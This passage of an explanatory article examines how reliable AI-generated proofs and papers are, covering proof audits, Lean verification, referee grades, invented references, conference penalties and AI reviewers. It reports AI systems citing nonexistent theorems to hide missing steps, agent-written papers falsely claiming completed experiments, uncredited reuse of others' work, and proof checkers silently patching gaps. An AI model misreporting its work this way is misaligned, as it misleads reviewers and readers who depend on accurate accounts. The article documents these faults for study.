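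| Expository omission | A derivation is missing, but a reader can recover it without changing the claim | f is continuous for 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, which does make it bounded, but the proof doesn't mention this | Add a sentence |
| Verification incomplete | The reviewer didn't check deeply enough to judge | The bound comes from a field the reviewer doesn't know | Nothing yet, but someone else should check |

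Only a confirmed error shows that some of the mathematics is wrong, and even then the theorem may be true.

A gap in a proof turns out to be an omission if someone supplies the missing argument, and a confirmed error if someone finds a counterexample. Until then, nobody knows how much work a repair would take.

### The audit of OpenAI's ten proofs

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. An internal model produced the arguments, people prepared the manuscript with the model's help, and the model then wrote the main results in Lean, a proof-checking language. Sienicki and Sienicki examined 18 assessments of the ten chapters, at least one per chapter. No confirmed error remains in any main result.

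The 18 assessments vary in depth, and not all are independent checks of complete proofs. Three chapters have only one report each. One reviewer of chapter 1 recalculated its central constant, ½ log₂(2π/e) ≈ 0.604, but didn't rederive every estimate behind it. Sienicki and Sienicki also wrote part of the record they assess.

One of their own contributions was an objection to chapter 6 that they later withdrew. The chapter is about players who share quantum particles and play n copies of a game at once. Let Wᵢ mean that they win copy i, and W̄ᵢ that they lose it. D is a set of copies, and W_D means that the players win all of them. One condition in the proof concerns the average chance of losing one of the other copies:

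(1/(n − |D|)) Σ P(W̄ᵢ | W_D) > δ, summed over the copies i outside D

The PDF text extraction software dropped the bar over W, which turned the condition into one about winning. Suppose the players win each remaining copy with probability 0.95, and δ is 0.1. The real condition fails because the probability of losing, 0.05, is less than 0.1, but the altered condition holds. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula and could even support a counterexample to it. The auditors withdrew the objection after they looked at the typeset page, and the paper needed no repair. PDF extraction also caused many of the false alarms in İlter's first count of invented references, so a reviewer whose objection depends on one symbol should check the original page.

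The reviewers were least able to check Chapter 8, which proves Ehrhart's volume conjecture. According to the conjecture, a convex shape in n dimensions has volume at most (n + 1)ⁿ/n! if its centre of mass is at a point with whole-number coordinates and its interior contains no other such point. In two dimensions the limit is 4.5, and the triangle with corners at (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2) reaches it.

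Neither of the two reports on chapter 8 found an error, but one recommended minor revision and the other major revision. The second reviewer thought several analytic passages were too compressed to check fully. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore classify the chapter as "verification incomplete", with possible gaps in the presentation.

The main result of chapter 8 also has a complete Lean proof. If the statement that Lean checked matches the published theorem, the theorem holds and the defect is in the exposition. Specialists would then have to rewrite the compressed passages, which could take weeks, but they wouldn't need to discover anything new to support the central claim. Without the Lean proof, readers couldn't tell from those passages whether the conjecture had been proved.

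In a milder case, chapter 10 calls an optimisation "direct" and skips the steps. The auditors treat this as a gap in the exposition because nobody has shown that the calculation is wrong.

Some of the volume's conclusions would still hold if their proofs were flawed, because other mathematicians' work also supports them. Chapter 4 refutes Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says that certain groups can be recovered from algebras built from them. OpenAI's model constructed an infinite family of different groups with the same algebra. Zhou, working separately and with AI assistance, found one pair of such groups. If the proof in chapter 4 failed, Zhou's pair would still refute the conjecture, but it wouldn't establish the infinite family.

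The result in Chapter 7 has even stronger support. The chapter shows that a problem about lattices (regular grids of points) is hard to approximate to within a factor of n^(1/400). Song later proved hardness for the much larger factor n^(1/8 − ε), for any small positive ε. An algorithm that achieved the smaller factor would also achieve the larger one, so Song's theorem implies the original result, provided that both use the same definitions and assumptions.

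### What a Lean proof settles

Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks every inference in a proof. Authors can mark an unproved step with the word "sorry", so a complete proof contains none. Such a proof rules out errors and gaps in the argument for the statement Lean checked, given the definitions and axioms it uses. The Lean proofs of OpenAI's ten main results contain no "sorry", but readers still have to decide whether the statements Lean checked match the advertised theorems.

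Small differences in wording can matter a great deal. Suppose a paper claims that an algorithm needs at most about n² steps for an input of size n. The first statement below expresses this, and the second doesn't:

- There is a constant C such that, for every n, the algorithm takes at most C × n² steps.
- For every n, there is a constant C such that the algorithm takes at most C × n² steps.

An algorithm that takes n³ steps satisfies the second statement, because C can equal n. Lean would accept a correct proof of that statement, but the proof would provide no evidence for the paper's claim.

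Such mistakes are a realistic worry, as the faulty translations in the *Annals* project showed.

The more a Lean statement has to define, the greater the risk that it doesn't match the intended theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, including a proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that the Lean version of this theorem is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard library, which leaves little room for a mismatch. A theorem about newly invented objects could need pages of definitions, any of which could be wrong. Leech and colleagues report that four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that its Lean statements matched the original problems.

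If the two statements differ, the published theorem again depends on the human-readable proof. That would be a modest loss for most of the ten chapters, because reviewers found their written arguments convincing. It would matter more for chapter 8, whose written argument is the one a reviewer couldn't fully check.

Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish the published theorem from the achievement claimed for it. Lean can't check whether a result is new or important. The reviewers of chapter 5 accepted its theorems on the permanent, a quantity computed from a matrix, but noted that its general methods were already established. They wanted the text to claim novelty only for the constructions specific to the permanent, a correction that changes a few sentences but none of the mathematics.

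Derivations in physics have a further weakness, because a correct calculation can start from an equation that doesn't describe the system. A pendulum of length L that swings through small angles has period

T = 2π√(L/g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The derivation replaces sin θ with θ, which is accurate only when θ is small. For a pendulum released from 90 degrees, the true period is about 18% longer. Lean could verify every line from the simplified equation to the formula without revealing this. If the paper is about small swings, the authors can correct it by stating the condition. If its central claim is about large swings, they have to start again from the full equation.

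### Correct proofs of a misread question

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes how Google DeepMind tested its research agent, Aletheia, on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Aletheia screened 700 conjectures that a public database listed as open. Human experts evaluated the promising answers and classified 13 problems as addressed. Five of the solutions seemed to be new, and the other eight were already in the literature.

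Experts marked 200 candidate solutions as correct or incorrect. According to *LeanMarathon* (2026), only 13 (6.5%) were "meaningfully correct". The word "meaningfully" is needed because the study distinguishes flawed proofs from proofs that are correct but answer a misread question.

Suppose a problem is to find ways to write a fraction as a sum of fractions with numerator 1, with the unstated requirement that the denominators all be different. The equation 3/7 = 1/7 + 1/7 + 1/7 is true, but it is a trivial answer that doesn't meet this requirement. A referee who checked only the steps would find nothing wrong, and Lean would accept the proof if the formal statement also omitted the requirement.

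Judged by how much of the result depends on the error, a paper that claims to solve an open problem but proves a different theorem is worse off than one with a large gap in its argument. A proof with a gap may be partly finished, but a proof of a different theorem gives no support to the paper's central claim. The authors can publish the theorem they did prove, if it is of interest, but otherwise they have to start again.

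Sometimes the flaw is in the statement of the problem. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) presents a Lean proof of what it calls the first recognised Erdős problem to be solved by AI on its own, with no earlier solution found. The database had stated the problem vaguely, so people had to settle what Erdős intended before they could say whether any proof had solved it.

Later tests avoid some of these difficulties. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) selected 68 open Erdős problems in advance, allowed $300 of computing for each, and required a formally verified proof of every solution, so a flawed argument couldn't count as a success. The study concludes that a current AI system can solve open problems of real mathematical interest on its own.

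### What referees found in AI proofs

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, provides the best evidence on how much work AI proofs need. It tests AI systems on research problems that people have solved but not published. The organisers didn't grade the first round, in February 2026. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model solved about five of the ten problems after expert review, and that most assessors judged Aletheia to have solved six.

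For the second round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran four systems themselves and had 30 experts referee the anonymised solutions (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Three were harnesses, programs that call a language model many times to plan, write and check a proof. The fourth was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
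|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| All | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 |

The total is 39 because an API failure stopped ProofCouncil from answering one problem. Momus also had technical faults, so its nine rejections may be weak evidence about the model it used. Excluding Momus, 24 of the 29 solutions had some defect, and 11 of those 24 needed only minor revisions.

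When referees weren't sure whether an error was minor or major, Abouzaid and colleagues told them to imagine that a mathematician in the field had corrected it. If the referee would be confident enough not to review the correction, the revision was minor. Like the repair scale described earlier, this rule classifies an error by how much work it takes to fix, but it relies on the referee's confidence, whereas the scale requires the missing step to be written out.

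The grades measure correctness, not how much rewriting a solution needs. A comprehensible and correct solution could receive minor revisions at worst, however badly written it was. One of Moonshot's solutions was mathematically correct, but the referees agreed that it was unfit for publication because it was far too long and used an important word without defining it.

ProofCouncil's solution to a problem about von Neumann algebras needed major revisions. The approach was right, but some calculations were confusing and unjustified. One referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to fix the solution.

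At least five of the 19 rejected solutions included a statement that they were incomplete. These were less dangerous than the ones presented as complete, because a human author would probably not submit such a proof and a reader who believed the statement wouldn't be misled.

In eight of the rejected solutions, an important step relied on a source that didn't contain the cited result or didn't apply to the problem. Such a citation can hide the fact that the hard part of the proof is missing.

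The clearest case is ChatGPT's answer to a problem about maps between four-dimensional boxes. ChatGPT quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove, attributed it to an earlier paper by the mathematician who set the problem, and deduced the answer in a few lines. The earlier paper contains no such theorem, and removing it from the answer leaves no proof.

Another problem shows how misleading the length of a repair can be. Take weights that add up to 1, give each one an independent coin that lands heads with probability p, and add up the weights whose coins land heads. For which values of p is the total always at least p with probability at least p? It fails for p = 0.4, for example. With three equal weights, at least two coins must land heads, and the probability of that is

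3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

ChatGPT's solution reduced the remaining cases to two lemmas and cited sources that don't contain them. The referees noticed that a slightly weaker version of one lemma is a form of an open conjecture, so no correct reference for that lemma exists, and repairing the proof could be harder than solving the original problem. Moonshot's solution used a similar lemma, which the referees confirmed was false by constructing a counterexample.

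Some confirmed errors are easy to demonstrate. One Momus solution began with two inequalities between quantities calculated from the sides of two boxes. Multiplying every side by c multiplies the left-hand side of each inequality by c⁴ and the right-hand side by c⁵. The ratio between them therefore changes by a factor of c, so each inequality fails when c is either very large or very small, depending on the inequality's direction.

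Other errors take an expert to notice. In a problem about a randomly changing curve, ChatGPT cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, but it holds only almost everywhere, meaning it can fail on a negligible set. The proof needed the stronger version at that step. All three referees recommended rejection, and the editors said that a non-expert would struggle to isolate the error. ProofCouncil solved the same problem with a new argument that the referees rated essentially flawless.

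The referees often found that solutions explained routine steps in great detail but covered the hardest ones too briefly. A long, careful-looking proof can therefore still be missing its main idea.

The organisers had chosen problems that several models had failed to solve in preliminary tests, so these grades probably understate what AI could do with ordinary research questions at the time. Newer models have also done better. First Proof (2026) reports that in the third round, tested in early October 2026, ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had solved five in June. The problems were different, but the page limit for the human proofs rose from eight to 12, so the new set was probably no easier.

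The gap between systems is wide. Every solution from a harness built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, contained major errors. The organisers introduced negative marks for wrong answers to encourage systems to submit nothing when they had no proof.

### Whether a second attempt can repair a proof

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, tested what happens when a model tries a failed proof again. They asked AI models to prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, which covers number theory as well as geometry. For each proof, a model could use only Euclid's definitions, axioms and earlier propositions. Claude Opus 4.6 went through the whole set three times, producing 1,395 proofs.

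An AI judge compared each proof with a standard human one and flagged 29 errors. It found 11 of these in a separate check for contradictory positions, an error in which each step looks sound but the steps can't all describe the same figure. A well-known false proof that every triangle has two equal sides makes this error by placing a point inside the triangle when it lies outside.

Two of the researchers reviewed the flags and confirmed 26. The other three flags involved two propositions about square numbers. The judge had marked the AI's proofs as incomplete because they left out cubes, which the human proof covers but the propositions don't mention.

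At least 1.9% of the proofs contain confirmed errors. The true rate may be higher because the judge accepted uncertain cases, and the researchers checked only 18 of the 371 proofs it had passed as valid but different from Euclid's. They found no errors in those 18, but that would not be surprising even if one in ten of the 371 contained an error.

Opus 4.6 then retried the 26 failed proofs, with a description of the error to avoid, and got all of them right. Retrying without the description would probably have fixed around 22 of them, because when a proposition failed in one of the original runs, the model had proved it correctly about 85% of the time in the others. No proposition had failed in all three runs, and only four had failed in two. The newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, made no errors that the judge could find.

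More importantly, every proposition in the *Elements* was already known to be true and could be proved from the earlier ones. The study therefore provides little evidence about repairing a proof whose claim may be false. In First Proof's second round, Momus twice tried to prove a false statement. Asking for another proof of the same statement couldn't have helped, because the answer had to change.

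OpenAI's October release provides better evidence about repairs to frontier proofs, although that evidence is still limited. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 papers for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 other proofs that had needed repairs. They consider such repairs normal in frontier mathematics. So 14 of the first 17 known failures were correctable.

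That share could change in either direction. Readers had only four days to look, and people often find and fix the easy errors first. A withdrawn proof may also return once somebody repairs it. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results, so any mathematical errors found later are more likely to be in the rest.

Some of the papers also depend on each other. One shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in rational numbers. Its 62-page proof uses two other new results from the same release. If either result failed, the proof would fail too, even if all 62 pages were correct, and the authors would have to repair that result or find a proof that doesn't use it.

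### Missing credit

A correct proof can still lack citations to the work it uses. In First Proof's second round, three systems solved a problem about paper Möbius bands by adapting a recent proof by Richard Schwartz. Two of them never cited Schwartz's paper, although they reused even its labels B, T, D and H. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a human who submitted such a solution would have been accused of plagiarism. All three solutions still received a verdict of minor revisions, because missing credit doesn't affect whether a proof is correct.

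The same defect can occur in much more important work. In November 2026 a committee of five outside experts, including Douglas and Gross, accepted OpenAI's proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is well defined in four dimensions. Their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier human work the proof built on. Adding that credit corrects the account of where the result came from without changing the mathematics.

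First Proof reports that frontier models now cite the literature much better than before. In the October round, however, referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied the October release, OpenAI commits to better citations and exposition in future papers.

Missing references can also make a proof harder to check. One of ProofCouncil's solutions called several facts "standard" when they came from recent papers. The bibliography listed those papers, but the text never cited them, so referees had to work out which paper supported which step. Adding the citations at those steps is a targeted edit that can turn an apparent gap into a checkable step.

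Who deserves credit for a result affects a paper's central claim when the paper claims to be first. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes an AI proof of Erdős Problem 397, which turned out to match a question from a 2012 test for selecting China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The theorem is true and the AI proof may be sound, but a paper announcing the solution of an open problem would have lost its main claim. The argument would still be publishable if it were simpler than the known one or gave a stronger result.

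## Whether one invented reference discredits the rest of a paper

Some conferences reject a paper over a single invented reference, even if the authors could delete the entry without affecting the result. They may want to punish carelessness, or they may take the reference as a sign of worse errors elsewhere. Punishment doesn't depend on whether the result is true. The other reason does, and it rests on three premises:

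1. An invented reference shows that nobody checked that entry.
2. Authors who didn't check it probably left other AI output unchecked.
3. Unchecked AI output often contains defects that invalidate the central claim.

In an interview with *Nature*, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, asked what else authors are "not checking for" if they aren't checking things as simple as their references.

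### Whether anyone checked the entry

The first premise looks nearly certain. Looking up a title takes about a minute, and a search for an invented one usually finds nothing.

But Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit, missed an invented reference even though he checked for them. In Lin's *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (2026), a Chinese-language interview, he describes using a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. He knew that chatbots invent references, so he checked all of his, and he revised the text several times. The journal's editor then queried a reference that the chatbot had invented. This led Topaz to start the audit.

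The computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2026), in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, tells a similar story about a friend rushing to meet a deadline. The friend gave a model a complete and correct list of references and asked it only to fix the formatting. The model added a paper that doesn't exist, listing the friend as a co-author alongside some well-known researchers.

An invented reference shows that nobody successfully checked that entry in the final version, though the authors may have checked every entry in an earlier draft. Human editors can also introduce errors after a check. A commenter on Hullman's post recalls a copy editor who added a major error to the second sentence of an influential paper.

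### Whether the authors left other output unchecked

Some evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond the invented reference. Zhao and colleagues found that in papers with unmatched references, the genuine references were more often to work by productive and highly cited authors than those in similar papers were. The invented references are also skewed towards prominent authors, so language models probably suggested many of the genuine ones.

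Other bibliographic errors also cluster in the same papers. Two surveys contained 11 of the 13 invented references İlter found, and one of them also had six of the set's 41 wrong identifiers, more than any other paper. Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, estimates that around half of the affected NeurIPS 2025 papers were AI-generated or used AI heavily (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*).

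All of this evidence concerns references and prose, and authors may treat their experiments differently. The person who compiles the bibliography may not work on the code. If the authors used a model only for formatting, as Hullman's friend did, the paper contains no other AI output to check.

Many researchers also regard references as a formality. *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* (Diomidis Spinellis, 2026) quotes a colleague who calls invented references "very much typos". Spinellis thinks conferences should stop demanding long bibliographies, and points out that Einstein's first paper on special relativity cited nothing. Authors who see references this way could be careless with them and still handle their data properly.

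### Whether unchecked output ruins results

The third premise has strong support when an AI agent does the research, since most of the agent-written papers described earlier failed their integrity check. Those failure rates may not apply to AI-assisted papers if people ran the experiments.

The premise is also plausible for mass-produced papers. Topaz told Lin about 11 papers that one journal published within a year. The same two names recurred among the authors, and the papers contained 15 invented references and covered several unrelated fields. Few people could do original research in all of those fields, so readers have good reason to doubt the results too.

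For ordinary papers, the closest evidence comes from 30,981 rejected arXiv submissions that Zhao and colleagues obtained. By August 2025, models had invented an estimated 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. ArXiv's moderators don't systematically check references, so invented ones probably accompany other faults. But the moderators don't referee results either, and a manuscript they reject may still have a correct central claim.

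### How much one reference should change a reader's mind

No published study seems to have measured how often papers with an invented reference also have an invalidating defect, so the numbers in this example are made up. Suppose that 5% of papers in a field have such a defect, and that those papers are four times as likely as the others to contain an invented reference. This factor of 4 is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by it:

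(5/95) × 4 ≈ 0.21

Odds of 0.21 correspond to a probability of 0.21/1.21, or about 17%. That is more than three times the earlier probability, but the result is still probably sound.

In the same example, 50 of 1,000 papers have an invalidating defect. Invented references appear in 8% of those 50 (four papers) and 2% of the other 950 (19 papers). A conference that rejected all 23 would exclude four papers with invalid results and 19 with valid ones, and it would still accept the other 46 invalid papers.

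| Prior chance of an invalidating defect | Likelihood ratio 2 | Likelihood ratio 4 | Likelihood ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 4% | 9% |
| 5% | 10% | 17% | 34% |
| 20% | 33% | 50% | 71% |

With a prior of 5%, the ratio would have to exceed 19 before an invalidating defect became more likely than not.

A second made-up example shows how the premises limit the answer. Suppose that careless authors, who leave AI output unchecked, write 10% of papers. Of their papers, 23% have an invalidating defect, compared with 3% of everyone else's, which again gives 5% overall. Let s be the share of papers with an invented reference that come from careless authors. If the reference reveals nothing beyond which group the authors belong to, the chance that such a paper has an invalidating defect is

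0.23s + 0.03(1 − s) = 0.03 + 0.20s

The earlier answer of 17% assumes that 72% of these papers come from careless authors (s = 0.72). If half come from careful authors who were unlucky with a formatting tool, the chance of an invalid result falls to 13%. If all of them come from careless authors, it rises to only 23%, because most careless authors in this example still get valid results.

A second invented reference shouldn't multiply the odds by four again, because invented references tend to cluster. But a formatting accident is a poor explanation for 18 invented references out of 30, which the *Lancet* audit found in one paper.

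### A similar warning sign: retracted references

Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, measured how well a related warning sign, a reference to a retracted paper, predicts retraction. He recorded which of 10.5 million biomedical papers published between 2015 and 2023 cited work that had been retracted by the end of January 2024. He then counted how many of the 10.5 million were themselves retracted between February 2024 and October 2026.

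Journals retracted 4,323 of the papers in that period. About 16% of these had cited retracted work, compared with 2.1% of the papers that weren't retracted, a likelihood ratio of about 7.6. But journals later retracted only 0.27% of the papers with exactly one retracted reference, because retraction is rare to begin with, at 0.035% for papers with no retracted references. Checking for retracted references would also have missed 84% of the later retractions.

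Much of the ratio came from differences between journals, because retractions often come in waves at particular journals. When Mohasel Arjomandi compared papers from the same journal and year, the odds of retraction were only about three times as high for papers that cited retracted work. Readers may likewise learn less from an invented reference once they know where a paper appeared and who wrote it. Zhao and colleagues found that senior authors whose arXiv papers contained invented references had 62% fewer earlier publications than senior authors on similar papers. If inexperience causes both invented references and faulty experiments, an invented reference should reduce readers' trust in a paper less when they already know that its authors are beginners.

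Citing a retracted paper is only loosely comparable to citing an invented one. A retracted paper does exist, authors may have cited it before the journal retracted it, and retraction is a poor indicator of whether a result is wrong.

### The study that would settle it

To measure the likelihood ratio for invented references, researchers could match each paper that has a confirmed invented reference to one that doesn't, from the same conference, year and subfield. They should also match the papers on the amount of AI-written text, to separate the effect of not checking from the effect of using AI. Experts would then examine each central claim using the code and data, without seeing the bibliography, so they couldn't tell which group a paper belonged to.

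If the true rates of invalidating defects were about 17% and 5%, roughly 100 papers in each group would give the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Sakai and colleagues have already confirmed invented references in 295 papers from language-processing conferences, which is enough cases for the study, though they note that they didn't assess the quality of those papers. The main expense would be the experts' time.

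### What conferences and arXiv do

arXiv's penalty is the harshest. In May 2026 Dietterich announced on the social network X that authors whose submissions show clear signs of unchecked AI output would be banned for a year. According to the text reproduced by FlowingData (2026), everyone who signs a paper as an author is responsible for all of it, however they produced it. Dietterich also gave the inference from one defect to the whole paper as a reason, writing that arXiv "can't trust anything" in such a submission.

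arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence" before it penalizes authors, and they can appeal. In CERN Courier (2026), its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, gives two kinds of example: an invented reference, and a remark from the model that the authors forgot to delete, such as an instruction to insert their actual experimental results. The penalty is the same for both, but a leftover instruction like this is much stronger evidence against the result, because it suggests that the reported numbers are placeholders.

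*Nature* reported in May that after the ban, authors could post only work that a reputable peer-reviewed venue had already accepted. But Sigurðsson said in July that arXiv asks for this in some cases, and typically lifts the restriction after three such papers. arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible, but if a paper comes from a collaboration of thousands, it leaves the main sanction to the collaboration.

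ACL, the language-processing conference, found references to non-existent literature in over 100 papers that it had already accepted for 2026. Software flagged the references during the final checks, and senior organisers confirmed each case by hand. The conference then rejected the papers without further review. The organisers wrote that a fabricated citation compromises "the integrity of the entire document". They later let the authors resubmit through the normal process, so the papers lost their place at the conference but could still be published. If someone had found the same references a few months later, the authors could have filed an erratum with ACL's online archive.

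ICLR also desk-rejected every 2026 submission with a confirmed invented reference. Its detection software produced many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people reviewed each flagged paper and authors could appeal (ICLR, 2026). The organisers announced beforehand that they would treat invented references as a breach of the code of ethics. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* now leaves more room for judgement. It treats a "substantial falsehood" produced by a model as an ethics violation that "might lead to desk rejection", but it doesn't mention invented references, and a single background reference may not count as substantial.

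ICML's 2026 call for papers doesn't mention them either. It makes authors fully responsible for AI-generated content, and breaking the call's rules can be grounds for desk rejection under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*.

Under its 2025 policy, NeurIPS can revoke a paper's publication if the authors used references from a language model without verifying them, but its board announced no such penalty when it replied to GPTZero's published findings. In the reply, which Goldman quotes, the board wrote that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of AI, their content was "not necessarily invalidated". It suggested that authors might have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked for a formatted entry.

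The board was right that an invented reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper, and the MuSR entry described earlier fits its explanation. But the board was addressing whether the results were valid, and the policy requires authors to verify their references. An author who lets a model fill in missing details without checking them has broken that rule even if every experiment is sound. The policy's wording contributes to this confusion because it lists unverified references as an example of content that is "not scientifically sound". Under the 2026 NeurIPS guidelines, authors remain responsible for verifying citations.

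### Punishing carelessness without judging the result

Conferences already punish conduct that has no bearing on a paper's results. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 398 of their authors had broken rules on AI use while reviewing other people's work. Those rejections are not evidence that the papers' results were wrong.

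Hullman defends rejection on similar grounds. She argues that a conference should treat an invented reference as it would an invented experiment, because authors cite earlier work to support their claims. In her view, neither the number of invented references nor the probability that the main conclusions are correct matters. She argues that excusing the reference as an accident encourages authors to keep taking the risk. She cares more about the signal for future papers than about what happens to the 2025 ones.

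Ansari also argues that these errors cause harm. References let readers verify a claim, trace its data and methods, and see who deserves credit, and an invented one doesn't help with any of these. Readers also waste time searching for it and may copy it into their own papers.

These are good reasons for a penalty, but an invented reference damages the result only if the central claim depends on it, as with the invented trial in the meta-analysis described earlier.

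A penalty for carelessness should therefore be judged by whether it makes authors check their work, and by how much harm it does. Natalie Khalil, who runs an AI peer-review company, objects in *Nature* that researchers banned from arXiv will post elsewhere. Dietterich replies that this is no reason for arXiv to host their work. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that arXiv may be unable to enforce it at scale. The ban can also punish co-authors who did not work on the bibliography, and rejecting a sound paper delays a result that other researchers could use.

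Another commenter on Hullman's post suggests rejecting the paper but inviting the authors to resubmit it. They would then have to remove doubts about the rest of the paper. For an experimental paper, they could supply the code and logs behind the main results, so that a reviewer could check whether those results hold instead of inferring it from the bibliography.

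## How well AI finds and repairs errors

Authors and conferences increasingly use AI to look for errors in papers. AI reviewers now find most of the errors that researchers plant in a paper's text, but they struggle to notice what a paper leaves out. When a model edits a document to correct errors, it can also damage parts that were right.

### Errors planted in psychology papers

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Paul Litvak planted 100 errors in ten open-access psychology papers. He ran the papers through nine configurations of general language models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. All eleven together caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from combining models that miss different errors.

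Litvak didn't measure false positives, so the scores don't show how much work the reviews would save an author. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors, but it wrote 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper. The papers also had flaws of their own, so nobody knows how many of the other comments were right.

### Why omissions are the hardest errors to find

The models easily caught Litvak's first set of errors, so he made the test harder by deleting text as well as altering it. In one paper, he removed the sentence explaining how the authors calculated their main outcome. The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. One of these was the deletion of a study's preregistration details (a research plan filed in advance) and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, a careful reviewer would ask whether the authors had tried several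 measures and kept the one that worked.

A reviewer can catch an altered number when it contradicts another number in the paper, but can notice a missing experiment only by knowing what the study should have included. Even then, the text will look complete if the paper falsely reports that the experiment was run. False claims of completed work were among the most common defects in the 135 agent-written papers described earlier, appearing in half of them.

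A reader also can't tell from the text how serious an omission is. Another of Litvak's deletions removed a statistical transformation that a meta-analysis requires. If researchers did the transformation but forgot to mention it, they can correct the error by adding one sentence. If they never did it, they have to redo the analysis, and the result may change.

In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) found that a model checking a proof sometimes supplies a missing argument itself and then accepts the proof without mentioning the gap. One of their prompts uses this tendency by telling the model to repair the proof and to mark it as incorrect if the repair was more than trivial.

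Asking a model to be stricter works less well than using several different prompts. One model identified 108 of 140 known errors with the strictest of 12 specialised prompts, and 137 across all 12. Some of these prompts also made the model reject more than a third of correct proofs. The researchers therefore combined the votes from several prompts instead of relying on a single strict one.

### Detection rates and false alarms

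Another benchmark, *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, also measures false alarms. Its researchers made four copies each of 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. They left one copy of each paper clean and planted up to four errors in each of the others: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one more general error, such as a method that doesn't match the results. A subtle numerical error might be a difference in the second decimal place between the abstract and the body, while a blatant one might make percentages add up to more than 100%.

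The researchers planted 357 errors and tested 12 systems. GPT-5.5 with a 978-line prompt and Skepthical had the two highest totals. Skepthical is the researchers' own program, which reads the cited papers and runs code to check numbers.

| | Skepthical, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | Skepthical, machine learning | GPT-5.5, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation errors found | 46.7% | 18.2% | 53.3% | 57.8% |
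| Numerical errors found | 80.0% | 79.5% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| Mathematical errors found | 73.8% | 75.6% | 77.8% | 91.1% |
| General errors found | 82.2% | 72.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| All errors found | 70.6% | 61.3% | 76.7% | 81.1% |
| False flags on clean copies | 2.8% | 3.4% | 4.0% | 13.0% |

Citation errors were the hardest to find, because a reviewer often has to read the cited paper. GPT-5.5 was much better at finding them in machine learning papers, probably because it had been trained on more of that literature. The coding agent Claude Code could download papers from arXiv but never did, whereas Skepthical is required to download them.

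The prompt also made a large difference. Claude Code found 28.8% of the errors in astrophysics and 34.4% in machine learning when given a one-sentence request for a referee report. With the long prompt, it found 61.0% and 73.3%. An author who pastes a paper into a chatbot and asks for mistakes may get much worse results than the best scores.

False alarms were rare overall but common in mathematics. Among the leading models and the systems built on them, 30% of the mathematical flags in astrophysics and 67% of those in machine learning were false, compared with 3% of general flags. The researchers used Skepthical's own mathematics module to identify the false mathematical flags, which may have favoured Skepthical. They also counted ambiguous flags separately, so the actual false-alarm rates could be higher. An author should ask for a counterexample or a corrected derivation before changing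 an equation.

The severity labels don't indicate whether an error invalidates a result, since a blatant citation error can occur in a background paragraph. *FLAWS* (2025) comes closer to isolating errors that do. It uses a model to identify a paper's key claims and then, for each one, alter passages wherever necessary to introduce an error that undermines it.

### Real errors and expert judgments

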